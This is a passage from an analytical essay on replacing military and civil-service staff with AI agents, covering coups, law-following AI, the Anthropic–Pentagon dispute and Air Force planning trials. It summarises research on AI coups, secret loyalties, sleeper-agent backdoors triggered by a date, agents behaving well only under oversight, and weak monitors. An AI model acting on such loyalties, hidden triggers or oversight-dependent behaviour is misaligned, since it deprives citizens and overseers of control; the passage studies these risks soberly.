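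A further argument is that war keeps producing situations without precedent, so commanders must reason abductively, inferring what is going on when nothing in their experience matches it. Wilcox and Metcalf hold that language models, by their design, can only extend patterns from their training data. This is the weakest part of the case, because it is a claim about what software can never do, and their support for it comes from exercises with GPT-4o in July 2025 that they themselves call anecdotal. The points about trust and ownership do not depend on how capable the model is.

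Those points are also less about layers than they first appear. An army could abolish its brigades, keep human commanders everywhere else and still practise the art of command. The objection applies when each commander has many more direct subordinates, because a commander with 64 can hardly know them well enough to trust their judgement.

Jensen answers, in American University's article, that bloated staffs already endanger mission command and that agents could shrink them. He may be right about the bloat. But *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) observes that over some fifty years armed forces have come to depend more on information systems and have also had more trouble with coordination. Although this doesn't prove that the systems caused the trouble, it makes it risky to assume that the next system will reduce the need for people who coordinate.

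### A smaller staff and its spare people

Josh Richards and Gabe Arrington take a middle position in *The Machine Staff* (War on the Rocks, 2026). They would shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information and keep most of the part that coordinates it and is accountable for it.

Richards and Arrington start with the running estimate, a staff section's constantly updated judgement of its own subject, such as how far the remaining fuel will take the force. They cite an Army finding that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need, because staffs give them raw data instead of conclusions. Each new speciality, such as cyber or space, adds expertise but also another section whose work the others must reconcile with their own.

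The first cuts would be to data collection and briefing preparation, which take many hours but little judgement. Analysing intelligence and drafting courses of action require interpretation, but they also involve constant comparison and updating, which software does well, as a trial at Nellis Air Force Base suggested. For these tasks, officers would question the software's analysis instead of producing it themselves. The commander would still decide how much risk to accept.

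Richards and Arrington agree with Dorsey and Botha that giving every section an AI assistant without changing the organisational chart would miss the larger opportunity. The smaller headquarters they propose would need less equipment and emit fewer electronic signals that an enemy could use to find it. But they would protect the experienced officers who can tell when an analysis is wrong, and their plan cuts posts within a headquarters while leaving the levels of command in place.

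They warn mainly about losing redundancy, the overlap between people that lets a headquarters keep working when its network is cut or it loses a section chief in a crisis. As an illustration, suppose a section needs at least two qualified officers, and on a bad day each officer has a one-in-five chance of being unavailable. If these losses are independent, a section of six falls below two about once in 600 such days, and a section of three about once in ten. Halving the staff therefore makes a shortage about 65 times as likely, even if software has halved the work.

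Real losses are correlated, which favours smaller staffs. One missile can kill six officers in the same tent, but two posts of three officers, miles apart, might not both be hit. An army can also install the same agent at every post, so it still has the agent if it loses one post.

But copies of an agent share its faults. Decoy formations or false radio signals that fool one copy will probably fool them all, and Richards and Arrington warn that a headquarters with too few analysts might process corrupted information very efficiently. In *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, Vredenburgh (2023) similarly argues that AI systems in civil agencies often act as indifferent bureaucrats and can make an agency's moral dispositions too uniform. Five copies of one model would check an unlawful order less reliably than the five separate commanders in the river crossing.

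Richards and Arrington also fear that a staff that loses the habit of planning without machines will be helpless when the network fails or the data become unreliable. They want the Pentagon to test different staff designs at one headquarters. Such a trial would be most informative if the organisers also cut the network and removed key officers halfway through.

### Cases that no rule foresaw

Civil servants regularly meet cases that the rules did not anticipate. Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019), in *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, ask which of these cases AI should handle, and their answer depends on how much discretion a task needs. They use "artificial discretion" for AI that either supports an official's discretion or exercises it in the official's place. Issuing a parking ticket takes little discretion, because rules can specify nearly everything in advance. Stepping into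 a domestic dispute takes more, because the police officer has more choices and is less certain of their results.

IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Risk Management in the AI Era* turns this framework into advice for public managers:

| Discretion needed | Front-line example | Management example | Suggested role for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Issuing a permit | Running buildings | Do the task |
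| Medium | Placing a child in foster care | Hiring, managing performance | Advise the person who decides |
| High | Emergency response | Setting goals, strategic planning | Find patterns in data for people to use |

The management examples matter most for flattening because hiring and performance management are typical middle-management work, and the framework gives AI an advisory role in both. Even an agency that automated every permit would therefore still have a use for managers, although it would need fewer if it had fewer staff. The IBM Center adds that after a disaster people need "the recognizable accountability of a human face", whether or not the response was adequate.

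McCann (2023) argues in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* that automated decision-making can fetter discretion that the legislature meant officials to use. For example, a system that accepted only listed reasons as "good cause" for missing a medical examination would narrow British benefits law without a vote in Parliament. Anastasopoulos (2025) therefore treats the choice of which decisions to standardise as a constitutional question in *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*. He proposes a "centaur" model, in which AI supports officials without replacing them.

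Supporters of automation reply that human discretion is often bad. Young and colleagues themselves list its faults: poor predictions, prejudice, corruption, and decisions that vary with fatigue. Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, add that ordinary errors by individuals and groups have led governments into major tragedies. Sparks and Jayaram go further in *Rule by Automation*, discussed in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024), arguing that removing front-line discretion makes citizens freer and more equal because nobody then depends on an official's arbitrary will. The Boston housing staff who hid files to defeat racial integration are a good example of the problem they describe.

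This reply is strong for routine cases and weaker for unforeseen ones. If the rules do not cover a family's situation, removing the official's discretion leaves the family with a decision designed for other circumstances. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, accepts that AI could reduce inconsistency among low-level officials, but warns that opaque systems threaten core values of administrative law. The range of cases that officials handle better may also change. The IBM Center cautions managers against assuming that human discretion will always be more effective, and recommends small experiments that compare the two.

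States may not respect the line, even if agencies ought to keep human discretion. Bullock, Young and Wang (2020) compared health-insurance auditing with policing and found that AI's effect on discretion differed with the type of organisation. They also concluded that AI may speed up the shift to "system-level" bureaucracy, where computer systems make most of the decisions that front-line officials used to make, even in organisations that had resisted it.

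### Where senior officials come from

An office that keeps only experienced people still has to recruit them from somewhere. Research cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) suggests that caseworkers need about two years to learn the job, including how to deal with families, lawyers and service providers. Inexperienced caseworkers may believe that using a scoring tool such as CANS makes them objective.

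In *The Machine Staff*, Richards and Arrington propose cutting the people who produce information and keeping those who can challenge it. This would make the problem worse, because officers learn to challenge an estimate partly by having produced many. Young and colleagues warn that artificial discretion may distance people from tasks that help them learn. Wilcox and Metcalf note that the judgement commanders need often takes a whole career to build, and fear that routinely handing thinking to machines will erode it.

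The damage a cut does depends on where it falls. In the organisation of 4,096 workers with a span of 8, the 64 second-level managers come from 512 first-line managers, so there are eight tested candidates for each post. If the organisation abolishes the first-line managers, it breaks this training path and must choose from workers who have never supervised anyone. If agents instead take over seven-eighths of the casework and the whole organisation shrinks in proportion, it still has 64 first-line managers for the 8 posts above them. The ratio is unchanged, so the training path stays open, at least for managers.

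Dorsey and Botha would leave training to their player-coaches. Others can point out that years of preparing slides teach a junior officer little about war, and that checking an agent's work on hard cases might teach more. Armies have also long used exercises to train people for situations they have never faced. Wilcox and Metcalf suggest that planners should think about a problem before they consult a model, and that training should push models until they fail, so that officers see their limits.

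It is uncertain whether checking work can replace doing it. As Richards and Arrington point out, reviewing a polished recommendation at machine speed is a different mental task from having built it. A ministry or an army could keep some junior posts purely for training, but it would give up part of the saving and wait a long time for the results. An American officer takes roughly twenty years to reach brigade command, so an army that abolished its junior staff posts now might not see the effect on its brigade commanders until the mid-2040s.

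## The case that many officials are a safeguard against abuse of power

A president who wants to shut down parliament needs ministers to sign the decree, officers to pass on the orders and police to block the gates. Each of them learns of the plan and can warn its targets, refuse to take part, or obey too slowly for the plan to work. A president who expects this may never give the order.

If AI agents did the work of officers and police and obeyed only the president, the president would no longer have to persuade or frighten anyone into carrying out orders. Such agents would be more like the personal trustees Weber described in earlier empires than like the officials he described, who had powers of their own. The fear is about rare, unlawful orders, so it would remain even if AI moved ordinary decisions down to the front line.

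### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) make this argument most fully in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought. They ask how a small group or one person could seize power illegitimately once AI surpasses human experts at tasks such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. They think this could happen even in an established democracy, and identify three risk factors.

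One risk is an AI workforce that is loyal only to an institution's leaders. Past coups needed some soldiers to seize key buildings and many more to choose not to resist. A head of state with enough military robots, and with AI agents to run the ministries, could manage without either group. A government could buy these systems openly, to save money or keep up with a rival state, and specify that they follow the chain of command. If that chain ends with one person and the specification doesn't cover unlawful orders, the systems are loyal to that person by default.

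Another risk factor is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could have a model trained to serve its users normally until it had a chance to help him or her take power. Davidson and colleagues give the example of military robots that pass every security test and later carry out a coup. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, so a model with a secret loyalty might pass it on.

Researchers have already built simple hidden triggers into AI models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Reacting to a date is far simpler than waiting for a chance to help with a coup, but a buyer who didn't know the trigger could easily have missed the behaviour.

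The remaining factor is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might control a system that plans, hacks and persuades better than any human team, and run vast numbers of copies while everyone else used something weaker. Davidson and colleagues expect the leading project could pull further ahead once AI does most AI research. The people controlling that project could then build up power for some time before openly breaking the law.

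The loyal AI workforce is the only one of these risks that depends on replacing officials. A secretly disloyal model, or a small group with exclusive access to a hacking tool, could do harm in a ministry that had kept every layer of staff. Even a loyal AI workforce would need machines that can physically hold a building, which goes well beyond Jensen and Strohmeyer's smaller headquarters. An army that replaced most of the officers between the president and the platoon would weaken the check on abuse of power, but it would still need the platoon's cooperation.

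Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share access to their best systems with several parties. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

### Losing influence without a coup

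*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how a similar result could come about without anyone breaking the law. States today depend on their people for taxes on wages and for officials, police and soldiers. A government that treats its people badly enough risks strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who will not shoot. The paper argues that this dependence, along with elections and courts, helps to keep states responsive. AI would gradually weaken that dependence as automated businesses paid more of the tax and AI agents did more of the administration and policing.

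States that depend on oil revenue are a rough comparison. Many political scientists, though not all, think these governments have less reason to listen to taxpayers. A state with an automated economy and civil service could have even less reason to listen to its citizens, because it would also need less of their work. Elections might continue, but a government that lost one would find it easier to ignore the result.

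Nobody has to intend this outcome. A tax office automates its audits because that saves money, and an army automates its logistics because a rival has done so. Kulveit and colleagues think that existing trends and incentives could produce it without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile AI system. A minister could defend each step they approved, and no official would receive an order that was clearly worth refusing.

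*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. But people who see their influence shrinking still have some left. Legislators could reserve certain posts for humans, and public-sector unions could strike while strikes are still disruptive. Kulveit and colleagues mainly answer that states compete, and one that holds back may fall behind one that does not. They therefore call for international coordination as well as regulation.

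### Fifty officials or five

An unlawful order might be more likely to meet a refusal when it needs the cooperation of more officials. Suppose, using invented figures, that each official refuses with a probability of 5 per cent, independently of the others. If the order needs 50 officials, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. If it needs only 5, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent.

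It is doubtful that officials decide independently whether to refuse an order, because they attend the same academies, hear the same news and watch what their colleagues do. The table below holds the average refusal rate at 5 per cent and varies only how much officials' decisions depend on one another.

| How officials behave | At least one refusal among 50 | At least one refusal among 5 |
|---|---|---|
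| Each decides independently | 92% | 23% |
| On half of occasions each refuses with probability 9%, on the other half 1% | 69% | 21% |
| On one occasion in ten each refuses with probability 50%, otherwise nobody does | 10% | 10% |
| All refuse together or all obey | 5% | 5% |

If officials are likely enough to refuse or comply together, 50 of them give no more protection than 5. But acting together can also help, because a ruler can usually replace one person who refuses, so stopping an order may take many refusals at once. Suppose it takes ten refusals among 50 officials, each of whom refuses 5% of the time on average. If they decide independently, at least ten will refuse about once in 6,000 attempts. If they instead share a mood of defiance on one occasion in ten, and half of them then refuse, the order is stopped in about one attempt in ten. A country's protection may therefore depend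 heavily on whether an order shocks many officials at once.

Fifty copies of one AI agent share the same faults, so they are close to the bottom row of the table. A ruler could test an order on a copy in private and reword it until the copy complied. Testing an order on a colonel is dangerous, because the colonel might tell others. Buying models from several suppliers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, would restore some variety. But if five unrelated models filled the 50 posts, each with the same 5 per cent chance of refusing, they would protect the country about as well as five officials.

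### Martial law in Seoul

South Korean soldiers and police were recently in this position. Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law during a standoff with the opposition-controlled National Assembly. The constitution lets the Assembly end martial law by a majority vote of all its members. Yoon ordered troops to drag lawmakers out of the Assembly building and tried to track judges and politicians (Won, 2025, *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*).

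Soldiers and police carried out part of the plan. Police blocked the gates, and special forces arrived by helicopter and broke windows to get inside. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, live-streamed himself climbing a fence to reach the vote, according to JURIST's *South Korea constitutional court confirms impeachment of president Yoon Suk Yeol* (2025). But the troops never cleared the chamber. Cho Sung-hyun, a colonel in the Capital Defense Command, later testified that his commander told him to bring lawmakers out, and that he himself told reinforcements to wait before crossing a bridge on the way. At about 1 a.m., roughly two and a half hours after the declaration, all 190 members present voted to end martial law.

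The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025 by eight votes to none. In its judgment, as quoted in The Korea Times (2025), the court held that he had used soldiers and police to obstruct the Assembly's constitutional authority. It also held that the quick end of martial law did not make his conduct less serious. According to the English text in The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, the Assembly could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their duties only passively.

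That finding supports the argument for many officials, although passive obedience is not the same as refusal. Soldiers who walked slowly and avoided force still gave the Assembly time. The calculation above leaves out this kind of resistance, so it may understate what reluctant officials can do. But the soldiers were facing a crowd with cameras, and the court credited the citizens too. We cannot tell from this case whether the soldiers would have held back if the crowd had not been there.

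Cho's role is more relevant to layers of command. He stood between a general who wanted lawmakers removed and the troops who would have removed them, and he could stop the reinforcements without declaring a mutiny. An AI agent that only relayed orders would have sent the reinforcements over the bridge.

### Officials who obey and officials who obstruct

In July 1942, a German police battalion of about 500 men was ordered to shoot Jewish women, children and old people in the Polish village of Józefów. The historian Christopher Browning describes in *Ordinary Men* (1992) how the commander offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen men accepted at first and others dropped out during the day, but the rest killed around 1,500 people. Many men refused and the massacre still went ahead, so the chance of at least one refusal is a poor measure of safety.

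A long hierarchy can make atrocities easier by dividing the work, so that the clerk who schedules a train never has to see who is on it. Those who see many officials as a safeguard can reply that regimes must work hard to secure officials' obedience, by recruiting believers, watching doubters and hiding what they are doing. The SS turned from shooting to gas partly because mass shootings distressed the shooters. Even the Nazi regime had to take some account of the people who did its killing, which it would not have needed to do with obedient machines.

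Officials can also resist lawful orders. The Boston housing staff defeated a lawful rule on racial integration by hiding files. If each of 50 officials independently has a 1 per cent chance of obstructing a lawful order, the chance that at least one does so is about 40 per cent. When a minister and an official disagree over a lawful policy, the minister has the better claim to decide, because voters can remove the minister.

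This objection is convincing against a general right of officials to resist, but weaker against the narrower claim that they should be able to refuse plainly unlawful orders. Unfortunately, officials who are in a position to refuse unlawful orders can also obstruct lawful ones. For example, a clerk who can deliberately lose a list of political opponents can do the same with a list of housing applicants.

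### Agents built to refuse

AI agents might be able to serve their users loyally and still refuse to break the law for them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agents this way. In high-stakes settings such as government, they would have to obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Earlier scholars mostly imagined translating a few rules into computer code, but O'Keefe and colleagues think modern models can reason about laws as written. They would also give agents legal duties without the rights of a legal person, which leaves open who should answer for an agent's mistakes.

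*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments must check whether AI agents obey the law, even when instructed to break it, before giving them public power.

Dependence between copies is an advantage for this proposal, because if one copy reliably refuses to help with a coup, all 50 will. A ruler cannot threaten their families or promise them promotion. Such an agent would also have no reason to obstruct a lawful housing rule that its users disliked. If it worked, it could be a better safeguard than the police at Józefów or the housing staff in Boston.

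An AI agent would still have to decide quickly what was lawful. Yoon used a power that the constitution gives to the president, and the Constitutional Court did not rule against him until four months later. A good agent might have noticed at once that the martial-law article allows special measures against the powers of the executive and the courts but does not mention the Assembly. It could then have refused to block the gates. But if the defence ministry had said that armed infiltrators were inside, an agent that received only the ministry's reports could not have checked. The soldiers could see for themselves who was there.

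Legal advice raises a similar problem. If an AI agent accepts whatever the government's own lawyers tell it, it will refuse only what those lawyers call unlawful. If it relies on its own reading of the law, its developer gains influence over what the government can do. Human officials face the same choice, but each decides individually, and they have had different teachers and careers.

It is also uncertain whether developers can make the refusals last. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, is fairly optimistic about the proposal's legal side but more doubtful about its technical side. She warns that an agent might comply during testing and stop when oversight weakens. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, cautiously describe the technology as "plausibly desirable", although it would have to be able to stop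 a coup.

The logs that AI agents keep, which Ilves and colleagues and other supporters also cite in their favor, help only if someone outside the ruler's control can read them. Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude AI models for American national-security agencies, has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. Such a system might help an inspector with access to it, but it would not warn anyone else.

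Both refusals and logs depend on who controls the model. A ruler who can retrain it, rewrite its instructions or replace it with a more obedient one can remove the safeguard from every post at once. Dismissing 50 reluctant officials takes longer and attracts attention.

### What a supplier can refuse

In 2026, Anthropic and the U.S. Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, fought over how much say a supplier should have. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the terms for defence work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

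In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not cover. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the company on 24 February that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

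Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged both designations, with different results. On 27 August, the California court found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising the government. The court also said that the department was free to choose another supplier.

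On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority held that this law does not require a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes its finding that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent tasks the company does not want the model to perform. A law firm's summary, Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), reports that the government's evidence included a case in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that the department feared a refusal during an operation could cost lives.

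The ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed similar rulings since 2018.

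For now, the dispute suggests that a supplier's contract is a weak check on a state. Anthropic could not enforce its terms through the software, and it could not directly see what the department did with Claude. It could refuse to sign, but the department could buy from someone else. In January, Hegseth had already ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause, so a supplier that wanted the same bans would face the same choice.

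Training gives a supplier more influence because a model can keep refusing requests after delivery. The appeals court treated that influence as a possible danger. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after deployment. A law-following agent would also have built-in refusals. Its supporters could say that it meets the Pentagon's demand exactly, since it would refuse only unlawful uses. But the Pentagon would have to trust the model's interpretation of the law during an operation, and it has already excluded one supplier partly because it feared such a refusal.

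*AI-Enabled Coups* gives some support to that fear. A company that can train an army's software to refuse certain orders might also be able to train it to obey the company, and citizens cannot vote out a chief executive. The California court found no articulable basis to believe Anthropic would sabotage its model, but a state would need some way to check this for any supplier. If a legislature chose the orders that agents must refuse, and inspectors independent of both the government and the supplier tested the models, neither side would have to trust the other's word. An "any lawful use" clause is a much weaker safeguard because it limits what the department may do with the software but does not make the software stop when the department exceeds those limits.

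## Whether AI agents can do the work of a staff

Anyone who wants smaller staffs needs evidence that software can do staff work at least as well as the officers it would replace. The American armed forces have run most of the public tests. The best known concerns courses of action, the alternative plans a commander chooses from.

### Plans in under a minute

In September 2025 the U.S. Air Force ran an experiment called DASH-3 in Las Vegas with a Nellis Air Force Base unit that tests command software. Six teams from companies and one from the unit brought planning tools. American, Canadian and British personnel worked on problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base and protecting a disabled Navy ship.

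Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, that the tools produced plans in under a minute. The Air Force judged 97 per cent of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard. Writing in War on the Rocks, Richards and Arrington based their case for smaller headquarters partly on this result.

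The comparison is between the best of several tools and typical human performance. Henley does not give scores for the other tools or say how many plans each percentage is based on. One of the operators, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions", good enough to start from but not to use unchanged. Even at 97 per cent, if errors were independent, a commander shown ten plans would receive at least one bad one about a quarter of the time.

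The conditions also favoured the software. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reported that the organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. The company behind the 97 per cent score had reformatted all this material so that its software could read it. A real headquarters would need someone to do that work, which the figure of under a minute does not include. People also had to add the effects of weather by hand, because the simulation could not fully handle them.

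Some of the advantage would remain in a real war, which is also unfamiliar and stressful. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered the briefing, unlike the best tools. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, said his team saw no hallucinations (invented facts). But he told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out. If all 13 steps took equally long, cutting this step from 19 minutes to one minute would shorten the process by only about 7 per cent.

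The experiment before it, DASH-2, had produced an even larger gain in speed on a narrower task, which was to match a given set of aircraft and weapons to a given set of targets. People wrote three plans in about 16 minutes, and the software wrote ten in about eight seconds, roughly 400 times as fast. But some of the software's plans would not have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and an officer would need expertise to catch them. The developers had only two weeks to build their tools.

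The Department of War said the software in DASH-2 was about as accurate as people. It also said that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. For one tool, a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to over 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 300 options would include 90 invalid ones, so the officers' work would shift from writing plans to sorting them.

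In May 2026 the Air Force tested several tools in a chain. One identified what was happening, another matched available forces to it, and a third generated courses of action. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking but could finish five or six in that time with the software.

| Trial | Task | People alone | With software |
|---|---|---|---|
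| DASH-2, 2025 | Match aircraft and weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, some not viable |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Plan for unfamiliar problems across air, sea and space | About 19 minutes, 48% valid | Under a minute, 97% valid for the best tool |
| Chained tools, May 2026 | Identify, match and plan | One tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six taskings in the same time, by one officer's account |

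The gain in the last row is much smaller than in DASH-2, probably because the measurement covers more of the process, including the part people do. This gain is also the most relevant to the size of a staff, but it rests on one officer's statement, and the analysis was still under way when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* described the trial. A later sprint was a harder and more realistic test because the rules of engagement changed while the scenario was running, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* gives no figures for its speed or the quality of its plans.

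### A brigade that kept planning for people

In April 2026 the Army's 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, a few thousand soldiers, used AI in almost the opposite way during a ten-day simulated war at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Its staff used language models for much of their paperwork, but officers developed the courses of action themselves.

Three of the brigade's staff officers described the method in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. When an order arrived from division, software listed its tasks, constraints and deadlines, and the staff checked the list. The plans officer later talked through the defence at a map for twenty minutes, while the intelligence and artillery officers added details. One tool transcribed the discussion, and thirty minutes later a second had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's order in the Army's format. Software also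 updated timelines and tables whenever the plan changed, and generated awkward questions for planning meetings, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through half an hour early.

The brigade produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each. The officers say this pace kept to the old one-third rule for planning time, and that most brigades are considerably slower under such pressure. They say they sent their first warning order within an hour. Their commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, put the time at under half an hour in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026).

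Bell said that battalions had their orders done 72 hours ahead in one defensive battle, and used the time to rehearse and add obstacles. The defence held against three chemical attacks and an attempted breach by robots. The software also processed more than 25,000 reports from drones and soldiers in ten days, or nearly two a minute. No second brigade fought the same battle without AI, so it is hard to tell how much of the result was due to the software rather than a well-trained staff.

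The drafts contained errors that could have killed people. The Modern War Institute article reports wrong unit names, boundary lines in the wrong order, invented control measures (the lines and points that coordinate units on a map) and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. Section chiefs caught these errors because they checked everything and already knew how an order should look, which is a reason to be careful about cutting people with that knowledge. The tools also ran on commercial cloud services over an unclassified network that nobody was jamming.

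Bell said the brigade did not use software to develop courses of action because language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". This seems to contradict DASH-3, where software did best at that task, but the tools and the tasks differed. Teams had built the Air Force tools to weigh fuel, routes and timing, and the winning company had prepared its data for the purpose, while the brigade used general language models that it had trained on doctrine. Air planning also leaves out the hedges, ditches and tired infantry that complicate a ground attack. The brigade never asked its software for courses of action during the exercise, so the exercise could not show that the software would have done badly. Bell's staff officers give a different reason, which is that choosing where to fight and what to risk is the commander's responsibility. They would presumably keep that choice with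 people even if the software improved.

AI can also let one officer cover several specialities. In an Army training exercise described by Small Wars Journal (2026), an officer with no expertise in artillery or intelligence used a model to write the daily guidance that a higher headquarters would normally send. The summaries had rarely exceeded three pages in earlier years, but now averaged 20. The article presents this as greater depth, but the staff receiving them has more to read and may need its own software to summarise them. In an experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College, also reported in Small Wars Journal, AI helped most with the text-heavy parts of mission analysis and with filling gaps in expertise. People still had to check that its output was realistic, handle the graphics and make the final judgements.

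### From detection to strike

Most of these were trials, but Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, has done staff work in a real war. It came out of Project Maven, a programme the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank that also published the designs for AI-assisted staffs, explains how the system takes a user from a picture to a strike:

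1. Maven gathers drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. U.S. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Image-recognition software searches the pictures and puts a yellow box around anything that looks like a military target.
3. An analyst checks the label and decides whether the object matters.
4. Maven lists aircraft, missiles or guns that could hit the target and ranks them by time, distance and fuel.
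5. A user selects one, and the request goes through the chain of command for approval.
6. After the strike, users look at new images to assess the damage.

People used to do this by copying information by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that staff had spent about 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it. Language models, added later, let an analyst ask questions in ordinary English, search for patterns across thousands of detections and get suggested next steps. Anthropic's Claude supplied these functions when CSIS described the system. An anonymous official said the language models had increased targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition.

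Maven's core is a set of tools that people operate step by step, so its record is better evidence about software in general than about AI agents working with limited supervision. It does show that software can do much of the work of finding, matching and passing on information between intelligence and artillery staffs. People also need to monitor the image recognition. Soldiers noticed that one algorithm's performance had dropped in changing weather, and worked with its developers to improve it.

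The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before the system existed, but does not explain how it got the earlier figure. The number of strikes on the first day of a war also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are in range and how many targets planners chose beforehand. A count of strikes does not show how many hit the right target. CSIS also asserts that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of analytical rigour, but it gives no error rates from before or after the system was introduced.

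### Twenty people and two thousand

Probasco (2024) reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* that the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, had matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war targeting cell that many consider the most efficient in American military history. The corps did so with roughly 20 people in its cell, while the Iraq cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

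The wording leaves it unclear whether the two figures count the same kinds of staff. The 20 people worked in the cell itself, while the 2,000 may include everyone who supported the earlier cell from elsewhere, such as image analysts. If so, a comparable figure for the corps would have to include the people outside its cell who supplied data and kept the software running. At least 21 companies had helped develop the system, and their engineers worked alongside the soldiers during exercises.

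Probasco also does not say what performance the corps matched, which could be targets processed per hour, time from detection to firing, or something else. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. These methods were reasonable for her main question, which was how the Army and its suppliers built the system, but they could not measure whether two cells twenty years apart did equal work.

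The settings were also very different. The corps worked in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that ended with live fire at practice targets, while the Iraq cell worked for weeks in a war, near civilians, against people who were hiding. Nobody has published a comparison of how often each cell picked the wrong target, how thoroughly lawyers reviewed its choices or how it coped with losing people. Some of the gain must come from twenty years of better satellites and networks, which would have helped a cell without AI.

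A large saving is still plausible. If Cukor's estimate held for the Iraq cell and software removed all the work of assembling data, 60 of the 2,000 people, or 3 per cent, would remain. This is a rough calculation from a remark in an interview, but the result is closer to 20 than to 2,000. The claim probably describes a large reduction in one kind of staff work, but its ratio is too unreliable for planning a headquarters.

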